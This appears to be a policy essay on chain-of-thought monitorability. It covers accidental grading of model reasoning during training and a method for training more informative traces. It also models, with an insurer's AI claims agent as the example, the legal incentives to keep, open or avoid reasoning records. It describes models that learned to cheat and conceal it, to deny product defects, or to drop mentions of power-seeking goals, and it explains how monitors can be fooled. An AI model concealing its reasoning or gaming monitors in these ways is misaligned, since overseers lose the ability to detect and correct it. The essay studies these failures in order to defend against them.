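Both companies have let graders see reasoning they meant to keep out of training. At Anthropic, a technical error exposed the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of the samples for Opus 4.6, most of them near the end of training. With Opus 4, the exposure seems to have resulted from confusion about whether the company wanted to avoid it.

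Redwood Research praised OpenAI in the same post for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed. OpenAI then built a system to search its past training runs for Anthropic's mistake and found that it had made the same one. So even well-informed outsiders couldn't tell which developers were keeping reasoning out of their rewards.

OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little harm. It found that the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the affected graders' scores, and that its models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. It also repeated the training of one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no difference in the monitorability score.

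Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees. The reviewer writes that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had raised about deploying these models. But small effects could have escaped OpenAI's tests. In the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Suppose the model wrote about wanting power in one in a thousand of the scored attempts, and the grader marked down only those. It would have marked down 15 in every million attempts overall. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.) The model might learn never to mention such goals, and its general monitorability score wouldn't change.

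The reviewer puts the chance that something like this happened at perhaps 3%. OpenAI's own experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning are reassuring about the properties they tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a rare confession might disappear much faster, and the payout target is closer to that, since it may take up only three words in two pages.

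Redwood thinks Anthropic could have caught its larger error cheaply, by having somebody look at 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is

1 − 0.92^100 = 99.98%

For the smaller error, at 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%. Redwood suggests testing for the rest automatically by changing the reasoning in some attempts, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the scores change. It estimates that setting up a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

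### Training models to be easier to monitor

Keeping reasoning out of the rewards only avoids making things worse. Anwar and colleagues tried to improve monitorability directly. They had a model attempt each task several times, and rewarded traces that carried information about the output that followed. In their notation x is the prompt, z is a trace and o is an output, and the reward for attempt i is

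r = (1/length of o) × [log P(o | x, z_i) − log(average of P(o | x, z_k) over all the traces z_k)]

Suppose an agent processes the homeowner's claim four times. The probability of a denial is 90% after the first trace and 30% after each of the other three, so the average is 45%. The agent denies the claim after the first trace, and that trace earns a reward because it made the denial twice as likely as the average. If the probability were 60% after every trace, the traces would make no difference to the decision and would earn nothing.

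The method uses no monitor, so the model has no particular one to evade. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code. And it concentrates on the least informative traces, so the model can't do well just by improving traces that were already good.

Anwar and colleagues tested this on models whose reasoning had become less informative in different ways:

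- A model with 120 billion parameters had learned to write shorter traces. The method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on a set of science questions and kept 80.2% of the saving in length. On competition maths it recovered only 23.6%.
- A small coding model had learned to cheat and conceal it. After the new training, it cheated on 26.6% of tasks instead of 86.3%, and a monitor caught far more of the remaining cheating.
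- A customer-service model had learned to deny known product defects. Denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 93.1% of them instead of 39.5%.

The likelihood ratios worked out for the homeowner's trace came from the small coding model. Its "concealing" and "fairly open" versions are the same model before and after this training. So a developer can apparently turn traces that are almost worthless as evidence into fairly useful ones, at least for a small model. Longer traces don't explain the result. When the researchers rewarded only length until the traces were about as long, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating, compared with 37.4% under their own method.

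The method also helped models whose reasoning nobody had degraded. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, and the traces became slightly shorter.

These results are encouraging, but they wouldn't necessarily help the homeowner. The reward measures what a trace adds beyond the prompt, and the payout target is in the prompt. If the target pushes the agent towards denial whatever the trace says, mentioning the target doesn't change the probability of a denial, so the model gets no reward for it. A developer would need other training to get the model to mention the target, or would have to reduce the target's influence.

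Much of the gain also came from better behaviour rather than more candid traces, because the coding model mostly switched to honest solutions that it could already write. This benefits the model's users, but it is weaker evidence on whether the method can make a misbehaving model disclose its misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how well the gains would hold up under further training, deliberate attempts at evasion, or improvements in reasoning without text.

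### What people do when others may read their records

Companies may be harder to keep honest than models, because they know what a lawsuit costs. For years, Google automatically deleted one-to-one internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee turned the history on. After Epic Games sued over Google's app store in 2020, Google had a duty to preserve relevant messages, but it let employees decide which chats to keep. In some of the chats that survived, employees reminded each other to turn the history off before discussing sensitive subjects.

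Courts responded differently. In March 2023 Judge James Donato found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve evidence and had intended to keep evidence from the other side. He ordered Google to pay some of Epic's legal costs, and later told the jury they could assume the missing chats were unfavourable to Google. The jury found for Epic that December. In the government's case about Google's search engine, Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". He imposed no sanction because Google lost anyway. Judge Leonie Brinkema did much the same in the advertising case in 2025.

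Google lost all three cases despite deleting the chats. But nobody knows what the chats contained, and only one of the courts imposed a real consequence for deleting them. An insurer's lawyer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to have no candid record than to delete one that must be kept. For AI agents, avoiding a candid record could mean zero data retention, committing to a bland summary instead of the raw trace, or using a model that reasons without text.

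The best evidence on how a record changes the discussion itself comes from the Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s, but members generally believed that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts of the old meetings existed, and the committee soon agreed to publish transcripts after five years. In a 2018 study of the change, the economists Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort members' remarks by topic and compared newer members with experienced ones, on the theory that newcomers had more of a reputation to build.

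The researchers found that newer members prepared better once they knew the public would read their words. When describing the economy, these members covered more topics and cited more numbers. But when the committee discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less and talked more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. The researchers also measured whose topics others later took up, and the results suggested that the better preparation mattered more than the conformity.

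The Federal Reserve's experience is mildly encouraging about transparency overall, but less encouraging about auditing motives. The homeowner wants to see the equivalent of the second discussion, where people became more careful about what they said. A company would probably respond as the committee did, giving well-organised reasoning about plumbers' reports and saying less about payout targets. Training can have the same effect on a model, even though it has no reputation to build, if it rewards traces that look good to an auditor.

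### When a company gains by opening a trace

An insurer will keep and open its traces if it expects opening them to cost less than failing to. For one disputed claim:

K + P_open × D < F + P_closed × D

Here K is the cost of opening the trace, including lawyers' time, and D is the amount in dispute. F is the fixed payment for not opening the trace. P_open is the chance that the insurer loses the case if it opens the trace, and P_closed is the chance that it loses if it doesn't.

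Suppose D is $18,000, K is $500 and F is $1,000. If the trace is harmless, the insurer has a 10% chance of losing. If the trace shows that the agent treated the payout target as a reason, the chance is 80%. If the insurer opens nothing, the chance is 60%, because the court presumes that the target influenced the denial, but the insurer may still win by relying on the exclusion.

| What the trace contains | Expected cost of opening | Expected cost of not opening |
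|---|---|---|
| Nothing damaging | $2,300 | $11,800 |
| The target, treated as a reason | $14,900 | $11,800 |

The insurer saves $3,100 by opening the harmless trace and claiming to have lost the damaging one. A fixed payment of more than $4,100 would remove this incentive, and so would a presumption that made the insurer lose the case more than about 77% of the time.

If the insurer can't read its traces, it can't choose which ones to lose. On the earlier invented figures, 112 of every 1,000 disputed claims have a trace that treats the target as a reason. The average cost of opening is then

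0.112 × $14,900 + 0.888 × $2,300 = $3,711

That is far below $11,800, so the insurer should open every trace, even with the smaller payment. This is a strong reason to keep readable traces from the operator until a dispute begins. This already happens with rented models, though for other reasons.

However, one opened trace can expose the insurer to much more than one claim. Suppose a trace that treats the target as a reason has a 5% chance of leading to a $10 million lawsuit by other homeowners. That adds $500,000 to the expected cost of opening it, so the fixed payment would have to exceed $504,000 to make opening worthwhile. No legislature would set a payment that high over an $18,000 ceiling. A regulator would instead have to look at the insurer's whole record, and fine the insurer heavily if it opens far fewer commitments in disputed claims than in random audits.

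### When a company can avoid writing anything down

This assumes that the insurer has a legible trace to open. Suppose it can choose a model that decides claims without writing out its reasons. The insurer commits to an empty or nearly empty file and opens it whenever anybody asks. It faces no penalty because it has withheld nothing from the file. The homeowner has no trace to rely on and wins perhaps 10% of the time.

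Over 1,000 disputed claims, leaving aside accidental losses and the larger lawsuit, the insurer's expected costs would be:

| Model | Fixed payment of $1,000 | Fixed payment of $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes legible traces | $3.36 million | $3.71 million |
| Writes no reasons | $1.80 million | $1.80 million |

With the smaller payment, the insurer saves about $1.56 million by switching to the silent model. Raising the payment to $5,000 makes the insurer open the damaging traces, but also increases the saving from switching to $1.91 million. A harsher penalty for unopened commitments therefore encourages the insurer to open its existing traces, but also to switch to a model that produces none. If a legislature changed only this penalty, the result could easily be full compliance with no traces to read.

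Insurers do have some reason to prefer legible traces, because they can use them to find out why an agent is making expensive mistakes. If that is worth more than $1.91 million to this insurer, it will keep the legible model. But the difference in cost is likely to grow, because current models need less written reasoning than earlier ones did.

This can also happen without anyone intending it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models do more without written reasoning as they get better at predicting text. Every developer wants better prediction for ordinary commercial reasons. An insurer that buys the best available model each year may therefore end up with traces that contain less of the model's reasoning, even if it isn't trying to avoid lawsuits.

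Competition between developers makes this worse. If insurers find that one company's models produce fewer awkward traces, they will buy those models, and that company will gain market share. A developer could win this way without ever seeing an audit or training on a trace. After GPT-6 Astra's release, according to TNW, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". He worried that confused reporting would set off such a race, but customers facing legal costs could also set one off.

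To remove the incentive, the law has to penalize uninformative traces. In this example, charging $2,000 per disputed claim would be enough to make the legible model cheaper at either level of the fixed payment. Treating an empty trace as missing would cost the insurer far more. Deciding which traces are uninformative is hard, since a model can fill two pages without mentioning what influenced it.

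A regulator could use invented claims to measure how often a model's traces omit improper factors. It would put a payout target or some other improper factor in the instructions, find the cases where it changes the decision, and check how often the trace mentions it in those cases. An insurer using a model that omits such factors 80% of the time would pay more than one using a model that omits them 20% of the time. The regulator would have to keep the test claims secret and update them constantly, since developers might still learn to recognise them. The omission rate is still a much better target than the number of incriminating traces, which an insurer can reduce by choosing a model that conceals more.

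### A barrier between audits and training

The simplest protection for the model's reasoning is a rule that nothing from an audit may go into training. The rule should cover opened traces, reviewers' flags and, above all, the AI reviewer. The contract between the auditor and the developer should include this rule, and the auditor should run the AI reviewer on its own computers. Developers should also filter their training data to remove published court judgments and audit reports that quote traces, though some copies will get through.

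A strict barrier has a drawback, because audits are meant to lead to fixes. If the homeowner's trace shows that a payout target is affecting denials, the insurer can delete the target from the agent's instructions, which fixes the cause without changing the model. Telling the agent not to mention the target would change only the trace, and a court could see the new instruction in the committed inputs.

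When the fault is in the model, the developer needs to know about it. The auditor could report that the agent denies 30 more claims per 100 when a target is present, without supplying the traces or saying which words revealed the target's influence. The developer could train the model to make the same decision with and without the target, then measure whether it still writes openly about other influences. If the denials become fairer but the traces become less open, the developer should look for another fix. This would catch some of the spillover but wouldn't eliminate it.

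It is hard to restrict how developers use audits when choosing which model to deploy, because nobody would want a developer to ignore an audit showing that its new model lies to homeowners. The best compromise is probably to let audits block a bad model, but not let the developer use them to rank dozens of candidates. A developer would learn very little about how to fool an auditor from a handful of yes-or-no decisions a year.

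Outsiders would also need to check that the barrier works, because Anthropic and OpenAI both breached theirs by accident. A developer could commit to the exact text its graders receive during training, and an auditor could later open a random 100 samples. This check would probably have caught the 8% error. It would usually miss an error affecting one sample in 10,000, so the developer should also run Redwood's automatic test and let an outsider see the results.

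A barrier against training on traces isn't enough by itself. Redwood warns activists and companies against focusing too much on this one problem when spillover and inherited habits may matter more. Some makers of downloadable models have deliberately and heavily scored their models' reasoning in training. An insurer that installs one of these models can't undo that training with a barrier around its own audits.

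### Limits on use, and credit for candour

Cockpit voice recorders are a useful precedent, because pilots also worry about how others will use a record of their conversations. Under American law, the National Transportation Safety Board can't publish the recording itself, but it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript. People suing over a crash can't normally get the rest through discovery. A judge can listen to the recording privately and release more under a protective order if a fair trial requires it. The aviation regulator also doesn't use these recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences, according to the rules for airlines.

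Similar limits would make it cheaper to open a trace. A court could limit use of the homeowner's trace to that lawsuit, hide other people's details and keep the developer's rivals from seeing it. That would reduce K and remove much of the $500,000 expected cost of a wider lawsuit.

But the wider lawsuit might be justified. If a payout target affected thousands of claims, keeping the evidence inside one case would protect the insurer from people it had wronged. The aviation rules are tolerable because a separate public body investigates the crash, hears the whole recording and publishes its findings. An insurance regulator would likewise need access to the whole trace, and should be able to order the insurer to review the other claims even if the homeowner has to keep the trace confidential.

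The comparison with cockpit recorders is also imperfect, because two pilots have to talk to each other to fly the plane, while an agent may be able to decide an insurance claim without writing anything down. Limits on how traces can be used would make an insurer less afraid of a candid trace, but they wouldn't ensure that the model writes one.

Giving credit for candid records changes the same side of the inequality. In aviation, NASA runs a confidential reporting system, and the regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days. Similarly, an insurer that promptly opened a damaging trace could pay the claim without an added penalty. In the $18,000 example, a credit of a little over $3,100 would make opening the trace the cheaper choice, if there were no risk of a wider lawsuit.

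Courts should give credit for keeping and opening the trace, not for how candid it sounds. If they gave credit for frank self-criticism, developers would soon find it profitable to train models to write self-criticism that sounds frank, whether or not it reflects the models' reasoning.

### Publishing how monitorable each model is

Developers would have to publish comparable measurements of monitorability before an insurer could choose a more monitorable model or a regulator could charge it for choosing a less monitorable one. Davies and Bearman argue that disclosure would also change developers' incentives. A company would face some embarrassment if its scores fell, and a company that gave up speed or capability to preserve its scores could see whether its rivals were doing the same. Developers may hesitate to make that sacrifice without this assurance.

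The evidence so far suggests that embarrassment alone is a weak deterrent. OpenAI reported Astra's lower monitorability in its system card and drew considerable scrutiny, including questions from a US senator, but it released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman acknowledge this. Disclosure would have more effect if a bad monitorability score cost an insurer money in every disputed claim, because the insurer would then press the developer of its model to improve the score.

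Developers should publish measurements of how much their models can do without written reasoning, so that the trend is visible before the traces are empty. draganover wants every leading developer to report, as OpenAI already has, how the length of task its models can do without written reasoning changes as the models get better at predicting text. An insurer planning to keep records for 30 months could use these reports to judge how long written traces will probably be worth keeping.

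There is also a case for committing to readings from activation probes along with the trace. These probes check a model's internal numbers for signs of trouble, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of the company's own monitoring. Courts have no experience with such evidence. Training against the probes would also make them unreliable, as it does traces, so they would need the same barrier.

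*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that progress in AI capabilities must not make them harder to scrutinise. That seems right as a principle for public policy, but an insurer comparing $1.8 million with $3.4 million has little reason to act on it. Commitments don't narrow that difference unless the law also imposes a financial penalty for traces that omit the agent's reasons.
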